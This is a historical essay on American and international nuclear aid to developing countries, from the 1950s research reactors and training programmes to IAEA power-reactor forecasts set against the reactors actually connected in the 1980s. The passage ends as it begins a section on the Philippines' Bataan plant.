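India built its research reactors without an American agreement for cooperation. Its engineers designed and built a 1 MW reactor that ran on British enriched uranium, and in 1959 they were finishing a 30 MW reactor with Canadian technical help and American heavy water. India could combine suppliers because it already had the kind of engineers that the American programme was trying to train in other countries.

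### Who received training

Training grew faster than the number of reactors. The first Argonne course had room for about 20 foreigners, but TIME's *The Atom* reported 31 students from 19 nations there in the spring of 1955, with 32 more foreigners signed up for Oak Ridge. By February 1957, Argonne had graduated 116 foreign students from 34 countries. By June 1959, 1,021 foreigners had taken AEC-sponsored courses, and the AEC had helped arrange individual programmes for more than 800. The total reached about 2,500 by October 1960, according to Lay's 1960 memorandum. By then the IAEA had awarded about 1,000 fellowships of its own.

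These are respectable numbers for six years' work, but they are hard to interpret because they combine Europeans with Thais and Brazilians, and four-week courses with long periods of research. The reports do not record how many trainees found nuclear work in their own countries.

The AEC set up the Puerto Rico Nuclear Center to teach Latin Americans in Spanish, but only 42 of its first 182 students came from Latin American countries, mostly for short courses. Just two students completed the full nuclear technology course in 1958–59, and eight enrolled for the following year. Argonne dropped its basic courses in 1960 because students could now take them elsewhere. That made sense for Europeans with good universities nearby, but probably less sense for students from countries new to nuclear work.

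### What happened to four reactors

Thailand's reactor was the most steadily used of the four. The country signed its agreement in 1956 and had a reactor running in Bangkok in 1962. Tiyapun, Klaysuban and colleagues report in *Current Status and Future Challenge of TRR-1/M1 Thai Research Reactor* that Thailand has used it since then to make radioisotopes, do research and train students. It stands beside a university, which must have helped. Engineers later converted it to a TRIGA, the American design that General Atomic also sold to South Vietnam, the Congo and Colombia.

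The TRIGA suited inexperienced operators because its fuel contains hydrogen, which automatically slows the chain reaction when the fuel heats up. General Atomics' *TRIGA® History* reports that 66 were built in 24 countries, including the United States. NEI Magazine, citing an IAEA history of the type, reports that 38 remain.

South Vietnam's TRIGA reactor, in the hill town of Dalat, ran for a much shorter time before its first shutdown. Construction began in early 1960, and the reactor started up in February 1963. It was used for training, research and isotope production for five years, then stood idle from 1968, during the war. In 1974 and 1975, operators unloaded the fuel and sent it back to the United States (Vietnam's Nuclear Research Institute, *DRR's Brief History*). In 1979, the government of reunified Vietnam signed a contract with the Soviet Union to rebuild and enlarge the reactor.

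The Congo's first reactor started up in June 1959, when the country was still a Belgian colony. It produced 50 kilowatts of heat and closed in 1970. A 1 MW successor opened in Kinshasa in 1972 and has been in extended shutdown since 2004, according to the list of TRIGA reactors on the online encyclopaedia EncycloReader. The same list shows Colombia's reactor, a 30-kilowatt unit in Bogotá, as operational. Colombia had signed one of the first agreements in July 1955 but did not start its reactor until January 1965. The United States had let the agreement lapse more than four years earlier to steer Colombia towards the IAEA.

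War and political upheaval affected these reactors more than any design fault did. The achievements of the surviving reactors are harder to judge, because "operational" means only that a reactor can run, whether it runs for a few hours a week or constantly.

### Ghana's wait

Ghana turned to the Soviet Union for a research reactor. Its first president, Kwame Nkrumah, wanted electricity for industry and saw nuclear science as part of independence. In February 1961, four years after the end of British rule, the two governments agreed on a 2 MW reactor at Kwabenya, near Accra. The Soviet Union was to design the centre, supply the reactor and its first fuel, train Ghanaians and supervise operation for a year. The plan covered 23 facilities, including an isotope laboratory, a workshop and a waste station.

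Accepting one supplier made it harder to deal with others. Ghanaian leaders decided against working with Canadian scientists because they feared losing Soviet help, according to Möser's (2020) review of Abena Dove Osseo-Asare's *Atomic Junction*, the main history of the programme. Nkrumah laid the foundation stone in November 1964. In a speech reprinted by GhanaWeb (2015), he said he expected the reactor to be running by 1966.

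In February 1966 soldiers overthrew Nkrumah, and the new government stopped the reactor project. Accounts differ on how close it was to completion. *Ghana's Atomic Dream* (2023), from the Russian Embassy in Ghana, says all the parts were in Accra and ready for assembly by the end of 1965. Möser, following the book, describes the reactor as already almost completely assembled.

The embassy blames the coup for the failure. Osseo-Asare (2019), in the *Atomic Reactors* chapter of *Atomic Junction*, gives a more complicated explanation. Ghana had struggled to keep up its payments to the Soviet Union, later governments had trouble storing the unfinished components, and several subsequent reactor contracts collapsed because of political instability. This account is more credible because Osseo-Asare worked from Ghanaian records, British intelligence reports and Nkrumah's letters to the Soviet leader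 Nikita Khrushchev, whereas the embassy's article ends by promoting Russian reactors. Osseo-Asare also writes that Nkrumah's pursuit of a reactor angered France, Britain and the United States, and that all three backed the coup. Even if they did, they may have done so for other reasons.

Ghana asked the Soviet Union in 1976 to complete the project with a larger, 5 MW reactor. That attempt ended in 1979, amid economic trouble and another series of coups. Ghana got a reactor from China in 1994, with help from the IAEA, 33 years after the 1961 agreement. It produced 30 kW of heat, about as much as a dozen electric kettles and 1.5 per cent of what the agreement had specified. Many people who live near the site believe that the site has had a reactor since about 1966.

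The small reactor has been useful. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A Nuclear Revival in Ghana* (2017), a couple of dozen Ghanaian scientists and scores of technicians learned nuclear engineering on it, and researchers used its neutrons to trace the origin of pottery from slave camps and to date water in aquifers. The reactor has therefore trained roughly one scientist a year since 1994. Graduate students at a school of nuclear science that opened in 2006 also use it, according to Foy and Bosman's *Nuclear Energy in Ghana* (2021).

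The reactor has also needed expensive foreign help. In 2017, American and Chinese experts replaced its original fuel, highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a weapon. The head of the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission put the cost at more than $20 million, which the United States paid. Families whose ancestral land the government took for the site still dispute the boundaries and the commission's authority.

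### Were they worth having?

Critics regard the research reactors as prestige objects that a president could open, with an American ambassador attending, whether or not anybody had experiments to run. The AEC also had doubts. Lay warned in the 1960 memorandum that some countries would have trouble making full use of their new reactors, and recommended that the IAEA take this into account in its aid. The two grant projects that the AEC singled out as successes were in Munich and Israel. The AEC's reports give counts of agreements, grants, trainees and exhibition visitors (2.8 million at one fair in New Delhi), but no operating hours for any reactor in a developing country.

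The IAEA now counts more than 220 research reactors in operation in 54 countries, most of them over 50 years old. These figures measure how long reactors last, but not how much the early ones were used. Without data on operating hours, isotope output or research results for the early reactors, nobody can show whether most of them were idle or busy.

Defenders of research reactors argue that they give physicists, technicians and safety inspectors practical experience, and that some of these people later move to hospitals, regulators or power companies. The IAEA still describes a first research reactor as a possible stepping stone for a newcomer to nuclear technology. In a case study of Ghana's plans for nuclear power, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) likewise argues that a country with a research reactor already has trained staff to build on and some experience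 of radiation safety, security and safeguards.

Later history gives some support to the view that research reactors were a stepping stone to nuclear power. Of the eight developing countries that received American reactor grants, four (Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan) had power reactors by the mid-1980s. But these countries also had larger economies or strong strategic reasons to want nuclear technology, and they might have built power plants anyway. Visualizing Energy's *Where are the world's nuclear research reactors?* lists 71 countries that have built research reactors and 32 with commercial nuclear power plants, so at least 39 of the 71, more than half, do not now have commercial nuclear power.

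Ghana's experience suggests that a country could produce capable nuclear scientists without owning a reactor. Ghana had none for many years, but Ghanaians studied nuclear physics in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, universities at home added the subject to their courses, and several Ghanaian experts rose to senior posts at the IAEA. Some of these scientists made their careers in Vienna, however, and a working reactor in Ghana might have given more of them a reason to stay.

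On this evidence, the training was probably worth more than the hardware. Much of what a poor country needed also cost less than a reactor. In 1958 the United States began giving grants for laboratory equipment, from simple teaching tools to shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. The first fifteen grants totalled $1.36 million, or about $91,000 each, a quarter of a reactor grant. Lay's 1959 memorandum describes them as potentially very useful to underdeveloped countries because officials could fit them to what each country lacked.

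Sharing a reactor was another way to avoid underuse. The United States had planned an Asian Nuclear Center to serve several countries, and then a cheaper version. By 1959 it had shelved both because the Asian governments would not contribute enough money. Several of them were by then getting their own reactors.

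## Why power plants did not follow, 1957–1972

The first nuclear power station in a developing country, at Tarapur in India, entered commercial operation in 1969, nearly sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech. American officials had never expected large reactors to spread quickly, and in the policy paper of March 1955 they assumed that other countries would finish only a few before 1960. But they expected nuclear electricity to become affordable soon afterwards. In a progress report that Lay circulated in 1958, the AEC judged that nuclear power could become competitive in friendly foreign countries within five years. By October 1960 the AEC no longer thought this likely, and the reasons had as much to do with money and oil as with reactors.

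### Who would pay

In February 1957 the State Department and AEC reported that the government had budgeted no money for grants towards foreign power reactors, although it was already giving grants for research reactors. No one had requested a power reactor loan from the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that finances purchases of American goods.

Few countries could request a power plant, since only eight had negotiated an agreement for cooperation that covered such plants: Britain, Canada, Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia, France and Norway. Talks with Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, the Philippines and others were still going on.

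The United States was more generous with fuel, but this did not help with the larger cost of building a plant. In November 1956 Eisenhower approved a price of about $16 per gram for the U-235 in fuel enriched to 20 per cent, down from $25 the year before. In early 1959 the AEC offered to let some foreign buyers pay for their fuel later. The offer covered plants totalling up to 500 MW, provided their owners completed them by mid-1964. By October 1960, according to Lay, only an Italian company planning a 165 MW plant to supply Milan had accepted.

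The United States offered Western Europe much better terms. In 1958 it negotiated a joint programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six European countries, to build 1,000 MW of reactors by 1963. The United States would lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million construction cost, guarantee the price and lifetime of the fuel elements for ten years, and pay half of a $100 million research programme. India and Spain soon asked for special incentives too. In the report that Lay circulated in 1959, officials predicted "continuing pressures" of this kind from countries outside Euratom. They were prepared to explore a joint programme with India but did not commit to one.

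The AEC also expected the European plants to help the American industry. It thought utilities would have to build several generations of each reactor type before nuclear power could compete in the United States. Electricity cost more in other countries, so utilities there could build some of the "middle generation" plants, and the American government would spend less on development. This plan needed customers who could afford to lose money if a plant fell short of expectations, and poor countries had few such utilities.

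Even so, the first round of the Euratom programme produced only one qualifying proposal, for a 150 MW plant in southern Italy. If loans and guarantees on this scale could not persuade most European utilities, similar terms would probably not have achieved much in Peru or Pakistan. Lack of finance was a real obstacle, but there were others.

### The World Bank's one nuclear loan

The same Italian plant, on the Garigliano river between Rome and Naples, received the only loan the World Bank has made for nuclear power. The Bank and the Italian government agreed in July 1957 to study a nuclear station in southern Italy. The World Bank's *Senn Nuclear Power Plant for Italy* (2008) explains that they chose the site partly for its cooling water and partly because the plant could easily connect to the large network of the utilities that owned it.

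The Bank announced the loan on 16 September 1959. According to the Bank's archive, quoted in Power Magazine, the $40 million covered almost two thirds of the construction cost. The plant therefore cost a little over $60 million, or more than $400 per kilowatt.

In *Tennessee valley in Southern Italy*, Mascolo (2022) writes that the World Bank and Italy intended Garigliano as a model for nuclear stations around the world. It was a difficult model for a poor country to copy. Southern Italy was poor by European standards, but the plant's owners had an extensive grid and experienced engineers. Non-government borrowers also needed a guarantee from their government, as a Bank speaker explained while the loan was under discussion.

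The Bank never made another nuclear loan. Power Magazine attributes this to a generally bad experience with the first, for Garigliano. That may explain the later refusals, but the plant did not start up until the mid-1960s, so its operating record cannot explain the lack of new loans before then. The falling price of oil is a more likely reason. NucNet's *Nuclear Finance* dates the Bank's formal decision against nuclear lending to 2013, and the Bank reversed it in 2025.

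The World Bank was an important source of long-term loans for dams and power stations in developing countries. Without its loans, a government that wanted a reactor had to borrow from the country selling it.

### The small reactors that stayed in America

In September 1955 the AEC had invited American companies to propose small nuclear plants suitable for export. It received seven proposals, for plants of 5 to 40 MW, and accepted four. The State Department and AEC reported in 1957 that the four plants would produce 10 to 25 MW each and that their builders expected to finish them between 1959 and 1962.

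Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, attached a dissent to the same report. He wanted the government to build a few large reactors of different types immediately, and had predicted that Shippingport would be the only American plant producing large amounts of nuclear electricity by 1960. He was nearly right, though a larger plant near Chicago was also running by October 1960.

The small plants made slow progress. In 1958–59 the AEC dropped two projects from its demonstration programme because their designs were not developed enough. By late 1960 five American plants of between 10 and 25 MW were under construction. They included a 22 MW plant for a rural electricity cooperative at Elk River, Minnesota, an 11 MW plant for the town of Piqua, Ohio, and a 16 MW plant in Puerto Rico, an American territory. These three eventually produced electricity, but their owners had shut them down by the end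 of 1968, and no developing country bought a copy of any of them.

By early 1957, two American companies with operations abroad had also proposed three reactors in Latin America and one in the Philippines. They had awarded contracts for the Latin American plants and were evaluating bids for the Philippine one. An American manufacturer had also arranged to supply a 10 MW reactor to the Dominican Republic. None of these five plants was built. Latin America had no working power reactor until 1974, and the Philippines has never operated one.

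The American reports describe several obstacles, though they do not explain why each project failed. The contracts came before the agreements that would have allowed the United States to supply the fuel. In mid-1959 the Dominican Republic and the Philippines still had agreements for research only. Brazil, Peru, Cuba and Venezuela had signed agreements covering power, but none had taken effect. Brazil had not ratified its agreement after almost two years, a change of government had delayed Venezuela's, and Cuba had signed less than four months before the revolution of January 1959. American manufacturers also worried about who would pay the victims of an accident abroad, and governments had not yet agreed on international rules for this.

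Better agreements might not have saved the projects. A 10 MW reactor suited a small grid, but its electricity was expensive. In 1959 the AEC described plants of 5 to 40 MW as potentially useful to underdeveloped areas, "if proven economic". A year later it expected large reactors to compete in higher-cost parts of the United States by 1963, but listed competitive small plants among its long-range goals.

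The IAEA took up the search for a small reactor in 1958. Fischer, who worked at the agency from its first year until 1981, describes the search in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. At first, "small" meant up to about 50 MW. In the early 1960s the agency studied possible plants in the Philippines, Pakistan, South Korea, Thailand and Yugoslavia. Pakistan, South Korea and Yugoslavia later built and operated power reactors. In a 1968–69 survey, the agency considered plants of 100 to 500 MW because manufacturers had moved to larger designs.

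The market began to change in December 1963, when General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a price that could compete with coal and oil. By 1967 American utilities had ordered more than 50 reactors. The price was misleading, since manufacturers lost large sums on the fixed-price plants they sold in those years. It was also for a plant of more than 500 MW, which was too large for most developing countries under the one-tenth rule.

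In the IAEA's survey, developing countries said they expected to install 20,000 to 25,000 MW of nuclear plants between 1970 and 1980. In 1985, by Fischer's count, the developing countries of Latin America, Asia and Africa had less than 10,000 MW, about half of it in Taiwan.

### Cheaper coal and oil

In 1955 Eisenhower defended reactors for poor countries by pointing out that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal. The Suez crisis interrupted Europe's oil supplies the following year and made nuclear power look even more useful. Euratom's planners spoke of 15,000 MW of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, a target that the State Department and AEC called feasible.

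By 1959 Western Europe had too much coal. Lay's report for that year also mentions new oil discoveries around the world, large gas reserves in the Sahara, calmer politics in the Middle East and slower economic growth, which reduced energy demand. Euratom lowered its forecast for 1970 to 9,600 MW. Britain had already postponed completion of its nuclear programme from 1965 to 1966.

Cheaper oil was a particular risk for a utility that had borrowed to build a reactor, because its repayments stayed the same while its savings on fuel shrank. A utility with an oil-fired plant benefited from the lower price immediately.

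In a report of October 1960, the AEC withdrew its five-year aim of bringing competitive nuclear power to "high cost areas in friendly countries, especially in Europe", which it had adopted only about two years earlier. It now considered the aim unlikely to be met. Neither the United States nor Britain had sold a large power reactor abroad in the fifteen months before the report.

Falling fuel prices hurt the nuclear programme but not the power-starved areas Eisenhower had spoken of. Oil-fired stations were cheaper to build than nuclear ones and came in sizes that small grids could handle. A developing country that imported oil could produce more electricity for the same money in 1960 than at 1956 prices. The failure to deliver reactors in these years was therefore a smaller loss to poor countries than the speeches suggested, although countries that relied on oil became vulnerable to any later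 rise in its price.

In the 1960s the promoters of nuclear power also proposed using it to remove salt from sea water in dry countries. A reactor would produce both electricity and fresh water, and farmers would use the water to irrigate deserts. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson took a personal interest. Chile, Mexico, Peru, Tunisia and Turkey were among the countries that asked the IAEA for advice. American and Mexican planners worked on a plant near the Gulf of California that would generate 1,600 MW.

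The idea's weakness was again its cost. At an IAEA symposium in October 1965, American experts estimated that water from the Mexican project would cost about 6 US cents per cubic metre, even on favourable assumptions. Large-scale farming needed water at 1 to 2 cents. Fischer reports that only one of the large projects was built, a Soviet plant on the Caspian Sea.

### Why the IAEA never became a fuel bank

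The IAEA's statute allowed it to hold and distribute nuclear material, as Eisenhower had proposed, and to build stores and hire guards. The United States promised 5,000 kilograms of U-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and others offered uranium or similar raw material. Only tiny amounts went to Vienna, and the agency built no stores and hired no guards.

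In *Looking back* (1987), Fischer blames the market. By 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, competitive nuclear power was much further away than Eisenhower had imagined, and the agency would have had few customers. American officials gave a similar explanation in 1960. Uranium ore had been scarce in 1953 but was now in surplus, and power plants had not created the expected demand.

This is convincing for natural uranium, which a buyer could easily get elsewhere, but less so for enriched uranium, which still came from very few countries. The AEC knew in 1958 that some governments were reluctant to build reactors that only the United States could fuel. An international supplier might have reassured them.

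But the United States competed with the IAEA, which it had helped to create. American law did not allow the government to supply the agency on better terms than it offered domestic users, so the agency could not undercut the price of fuel that countries bought directly from Washington. Fischer adds that the United States preferred direct agreements because they let it choose its partners, and because the IAEA did not yet have effective safeguards. Buyers also found direct deals simpler and quicker. Sterling Cole, the agency's first director general and a former American congressman, objected to the policy but failed to change it.

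A better-supplied bank would probably not have attracted India, the developing country with the most ambitious nuclear programme. India wanted to avoid dependence on the United States, but it also led the opposition to the IAEA safeguards that would have come with the agency's fuel.

The IAEA had little to do as a supplier, as its first sale shows. In September 1958 Japan asked it for three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor. Canada donated the uranium and shipped it directly to Japan, so the agency was only formally the supplier. Japan could have bought the uranium on the open market, and Fischer concludes that it made the request to get the agency's procedures working.

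The IAEA had no money to build power plants either. The commission that planned its first programme suggested a limited number of reactors for training, research and electricity, but recognised that outsiders would have to finance them, and nothing came of the suggestion. Member states had to contribute to the agency's administrative budget, but its practical work, including fellowships, depended largely on donations.

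For 1960 the agency hoped to raise $1.5 million in this way. The United States gave $500,000, and by October American officials expected at most another $500,000 from all the other members combined, which left the fund at least a third short of its target. The United States had also promised up to $250,000 to match contributions above $1 million, but it paid none of this because the total did not exceed that amount. At Garigliano's cost per kilowatt, even the full $1.5 million would have paid for less than 4 MW of nuclear plant.

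### The first plants: Tarapur, KANUPP and Atucha

India invited international bids for a 300 MW nuclear station near Bombay on 10 October 1960. It was an unusually strong customer, with its own reactor engineers and a large industrial city to supply. It had also spoken of having 1,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 1966, but it missed that target completely. American officials had heard that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on attractive credit terms and without safeguards.

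General Electric won the contract for the station, at Tarapur, and work began in 1964. That year India also began building a second station, in Rajasthan, with a Canadian reactor of about 220 MW. Pakistan and Argentina followed with one plant each.

| Plant | Supplier | Electric output | Fuel | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur, India | General Electric, United States | 2 × 210 MW | Enriched uranium | 1969 |
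| KANUPP, Pakistan | Canadian General Electric | 137 MW | Natural uranium | 1972 |
| Atucha, Argentina | Siemens, West Germany | about 320 MW | Natural uranium | 1974 |

The supplier's government helped finance each of the three. For Tarapur, the United States lent India $80 million over 40 years at 0.75 per cent interest. The loan paid for imported equipment and services, and India covered the local costs. The whole station cost more than $100 million, though the dollar figure depends on the exchange rate used, because India devalued the rupee during construction.

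Canada financed most of the roughly $60 million cost of KANUPP, near Karachi, with cheap aid and ordinary export credit. Siemens charged Argentina about $70 million for Atucha, which West German credit covered. A kilowatt of capacity seems to have cost about twice as much at KANUPP, by far the smallest plant, as at Atucha, though these figures are approximate and use different accounting bases.

The plants performed very differently. Tarapur had equipment faults and an unsteady grid, and its load factor was only about a third in 1971 and 1972. KANUPP's lifetime load factor, to its closure in 2021, was also below a third, although much of the lost output followed Canada's withdrawal of fuel and spare parts in the 1970s. Atucha's load factor was above 80 per cent in 1975, its first full year. A developing country could therefore run a reactor as well as an industrial country could, at least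 with a suitable grid and a good supply of engineers.

Tarapur's cheap loan did much to make up for the station's poor operation. Ignoring the years of grace before repayment began, a loan of $80 million over 40 years at 0.75 per cent costs about $2.3 million a year, or 0.19 cents per kWh at a load factor of one third. The same sum borrowed over 30 years at 10 per cent would cost $8.5 million a year, or 0.29 cents per kWh even at a load factor of 80 per cent. The imported part of the plant therefore cost India less per kWh than it would have with the more expensive loan and a well-run station.

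Few developing countries could expect such terms. The United States had strategic reasons to help India, and Canada and West Germany wanted export orders for reactor designs that competed with the American ones. All three buyers also had atomic energy commissions that had been training staff since the 1950s. But even a large country with trained staff could wait a long time. Brazil announced in 1960 that it would invite bids the next year for a 200 MW plant between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, but it did not order a power reactor until the early 1970s. That reactor, from the American company Westinghouse, was three times the size of the one planned in 1960.

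## Forecasts, orders and debts after the 1973 oil shock

By the early 1970s several smaller developing countries had complained to the IAEA that nobody sold a reactor small enough for their grids. To estimate the market for such a reactor, the agency wrote to 23 promising candidates for nuclear power in November 1971, and 14 agreed to take part in a survey. All 14 were developing countries by the United Nations classification of the time, although Greece, Singapore and South Korea have since become rich. The IAEA published the results in August 1973, less than two months before war in the Middle East set off the first oil crisis.

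### How the survey worked

The survey staff began by forecasting demand for electricity. People in richer countries use more of it, and the staff assumed that each country's use would follow a standard path as its income grew. They expected all 14 economies to grow fast in the 1980s, from 4.9 per cent a year in Argentina to 7.1 per cent in South Korea. Governments also supplied demand forecasts, and where these differed a lot from the staff's, the staff did the calculation twice, so the results are ranges.

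The staff then used a computer program called the Wien Automatic System Planning Package (WASP) to work out how much capacity each country needed. The target was a grid that fell short of demand no more than 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. They subtracted the capacity of the dams each country already planned. Nuclear plants would compete with oil, gas and coal plants for the rest.

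For each country, the staff compared the total cost of building and running different combinations of plants from 1980 to 2000 and chose the cheapest. They gave later costs less weight because money not yet spent can earn a return elsewhere. At the survey's discount rate of 8 per cent a year above inflation, a bill of $1 million due in ten years counts as $463,000. A high discount rate favours oil-fired plants, as expensive credit does.

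In the main forecast, oil prices rose 2 per cent a year faster than inflation, while construction costs and nuclear fuel prices only kept up with it. The staff then varied the assumptions. The table gives the new nuclear capacity they expected in the 14 countries between 1980 and 1989, in MW.

| Size of unit | Oil price rises with inflation | 2% a year faster (main forecast) | 4% a year faster |
|---|---|---|---|
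| 200–400 MW | 0 | 3,200–3,500 | 6,500–7,800 |
| 600 MW | 10,200–10,800 | 24,600–27,600 | 26,400–31,200 |
| 800–1,000 MW | 23,600–29,400 | 24,400–31,000 | 24,400–31,000 |
| Total | 34,400–39,600 | 52,200–62,100 | 57,300–70,000 |

The forecasts were bad news for the countries that had asked for small reactors. A 100 MW unit was not worth building in any of the 14 countries, and the main forecast contained no unit below 300 MW. If the real price of oil did not rise, the market for units under 600 MW disappeared. The market for the largest units hardly changed, because in the model a reactor was nearly always the cheapest choice once a grid could carry a unit of that size.

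In these tests, the staff tried lower construction costs than in the main forecast, but not higher ones. They also left out any limits on foreign capital, although they estimated that the 14 countries would need $23 billion to $27 billion for nuclear and conventional plants, nearly two thirds of it in foreign currency.

Falls reports in *A Survey of Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* that the survey cost more than $600,000. The largest cash contribution from outside the IAEA, $75,000, came from the US Export-Import Bank (Eximbank). West Germany, which also exported reactors, provided more expert time than any other country. The sponsors evidently did not dictate the findings, since the staff published results that disappointed the promoters of small reactors. But few sponsors had a commercial reason to ask what would happen if reactors cost twice as much as expected.

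### The forecasts double, then halve

On 23 December 1973 the main Persian Gulf producers raised the posted price of light Arabian crude to $11.65 a barrel. When the IAEA's economists redid their calculations, small reactors now looked economical. Lane, in *The Impact of Oil Price Increases on the Market for Nuclear Power*, calculated the oil price at which a reactor and an oil-fired plant of the same size would produce electricity at the same cost. For a 100 MW unit it was $6.12 a barrel, about half the new price.

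That calculation used an interest rate of 8 per cent and a load factor of 80 per cent, which few plants achieved. The last column below repeats it with Lane's figures for construction, fuel and staff, but 15 per cent interest and a load factor of 50 per cent.

| Size of unit | Extra construction cost over an oil-fired plant | Break-even oil price, Lane | Break-even oil price, 15% interest and 50% load factor |
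|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $501 per kW | $6.12 | $13.80 |
| 200 MW | $326 per kW | $4.37 | $9.40 |
| 400 MW | $218 per kW | $3.22 | $6.50 |

Even on the harsher assumptions, a 400 MW reactor was much cheaper than oil at $11.65 and a 200 MW reactor was modestly cheaper. Only the 100 MW reactor was more expensive. The oil shock had therefore greatly improved the case for reactors, provided they cost no more than Lane expected.

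Lane also extended the survey to some 50 more countries, including Liberia, Sudan and El Salvador. The total forecast market for the 1980s came to more than 400 reactors and almost 200,000 MW, at a cost of about $75 billion. Lane warned that sales of small units would depend on the future price of oil and on whether manufacturers were willing to make them. Manufacturers were not willing, and in a foreword written in the 1980s, the IAEA admitted that 20 years of help with planning small and medium reactors had produced no significant results in the market.

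Other IAEA economists were more cautious about the early years. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm expected developing countries to have 10,500 MW of nuclear capacity in 1980, 47,000 MW in 1985 and 126,000 MW in 1990. They knew such forecasts were unreliable. The forecast for American nuclear capacity in 1980 had been 40,000 MW when made in 1962 and 151,000 MW in 1971, but had fallen to 102,000 MW by 1974. They wrote that the outlook for nuclear power had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster" and of the date.

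IAEA's *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* (1977) forecast about half the nuclear growth estimated in 1974 and attributed the drop mainly to the recession of 1974 and 1975. Expensive oil made reactors more attractive but left developing countries with less money to buy them. In the Philippines, the price rise damaged the economy so much that the government cut its nuclear plans and turned to saving energy and to hydroelectric and geothermal power.

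Krymm and Charpentier report in *Nuclear Power Development* that developing countries had 2,800 MW of nuclear capacity by 1978. Worldwide orders had dropped from 52 reactors in 1974 to 9 in 1978. Krymm and Charpentier blamed politics and public opposition rather than economics, arguing that large reactors still produced cheaper electricity than imported oil. That may be true of some rich countries, but it is a poor explanation for countries that could not raise a loan.

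### The Barber report

The most thorough criticism of the IAEA's forecasts came from consultants to the American government. In 1975 Richard J. Barber Associates completed *LDC Nuclear Power Prospects, 1975-1990* for the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had just taken over the AEC's reactor work. "LDC" stands for less developed countries. Strout (1977), in *The Future of Nuclear Power in the Developing Countries*, compared the consultants' assumptions with the IAEA's, which the consultants regarded as the case most favourable to nuclear power. For a 600 MW reactor, the two sets of figures were:

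| | IAEA assumptions | Barber's middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per kW | $420 | $712 |
| Discount rate | 12% | 20% |
| Load factor | 65% | 60% |
| Cost of electricity at the plant, per kWh | 1.31 cents | 3.25 cents |

By Barber's figures, electricity from a new oil-fired plant cost 2.88 cents per kWh with oil at $9 a barrel and 3.30 cents with oil at $12. A plant burning local coal at $15 a tonne could produce it for 2.61 cents. Barber criticised the IAEA for paying too little attention to countries' own coal and gas, and Strout agreed.

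Barber's main disagreement with the IAEA was over the discount rate. The agency used a rate close to the interest rate on a loan. Barber used 20 per cent, an estimate of what a poor country could earn by investing the same money elsewhere, such as in a fertiliser factory. A government could therefore borrow cheaply, build a reactor that earned enough to repay the loan, and still leave the country worse off than another investment would have.

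Strout judged that, at 1976 oil prices, nuclear units of 600 MW or more looked competitive in many developing countries, even at a 20 per cent discount rate. Strout also rejected the common objection that poor countries could not afford reactors. If a reactor was the cheapest source of electricity after allowing for scarce capital, a country that could not afford one could afford the alternatives even less. The logic is sound, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the reactor's cost. A country that runs out of money can also stop buying fuel for an oil-fired plant, but it still owes instalments on a reactor loan whether or not the reactor works.

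Governments also had non-economic reasons to buy reactors. Strout estimated that, on pessimistic assumptions, a 200 MW reactor might lose $14 million a year compared with an oil-fired plant, and thought many governments might find that a reasonable price for joining the "Nuclear Club".

In 1974 the IAEA forecast that developing countries would have 167,000 MW of nuclear capacity in 1990. Strout used Barber's work and lower growth rates to cut this to 74,000 MW, partly because the forecast of India's electricity demand implied economic growth of about 9.5 per cent a year in the 1970s. These countries actually had about 16,000 MW in 1990, nearly half of it in South Korea. This was about a tenth of the IAEA's forecast and less than a quarter of Strout's.

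### What the 14 countries connected

The next table compares the main forecast of 1973 with the reactors that the 14 countries connected to their grids between 1980 and 1989. The dates and capacities come from the IAEA's reactor records and similar lists, including Global Energy Monitor's *Kori nuclear power plant*. The capacities are rounded recent ratings, which slightly overstate the capacity originally connected because some owners later raised their plants' output.

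| Country | Forecast for 1980–1989 (MW) | Connected (MW) | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 14,800 | 780 | Laguna Verde 1 |
| South Korea | 8,800 | 7,200 | Eight units |
| Argentina | 6,000 | 610 | Embalse |
| Yugoslavia | 4,800–9,200 | 700 | Krško |
| Egypt | 4,200 | 0 | |
| Greece | 4,200 | 0 | |
| Philippines | 3,800 | 0 | |
| Thailand | 2,600 | 0 | |
| Turkey | 1,200–3,200 | 0 | |
| Chile | 1,200 | 0 | |
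| Pakistan | 600 | 0 | |
| Singapore | 0–2,600 | 0 | |
| Bangladesh | 0–600 | 0 | |
| Jamaica | 0–300 | 0 | |
| Total | 52,200–62,100 | about 9,300 | 11 units |

The 14 countries connected 15 to 18 per cent of the forecast capacity, and 78 per cent of what they connected was in South Korea. The other 13 connected about 2,100 MW, or 4 to 5 per cent of the capacity forecast for them.

Even this comparison is generous, because it counts plants that countries had already committed to by the end of 1979, which the survey treated as part of their existing grids. These included the Argentine, Mexican and Yugoslav reactors in the table and one of the eight South Korean ones, all of which opened late. If the comparison covers only the additional reactors that WASP selected, South Korea built about 6,600 MW of its 8,800 MW and the other 13 countries built none.

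The survey had expected the Mexican and Philippine economies to grow by 6.6 per cent a year in the 1980s, but both grew by around 2 per cent or less, and Argentina's shrank. Dollar interest rates rose above 15 per cent in 1981, and in August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debt. Other borrowers soon followed.

Much of the missing nuclear capacity was a loss to reactor manufacturers rather than to consumers, because these countries got their electricity from other sources. Turkey had about 16,000 MW of power plants by 1990, close to the higher of the survey's two forecasts for the end of the decade, and none of it was nuclear. It had built dams and burned its own lignite, a low-grade coal. Thailand used natural gas from its offshore fields. Mexico, which was expected to have more reactors than any other country on the list, found enormous oil reserves in the 1970s.

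### Bataan

The Philippines built a reactor but never switched it on. World Nuclear News' *Korea to assess rehabilitation of Philippine plant* describes the project as a response to the 1973 oil crisis, although the government had been studying nuclear power since 1964. An IAEA mission had already helped review a study of whether a reactor would suit Luzon, the main island.

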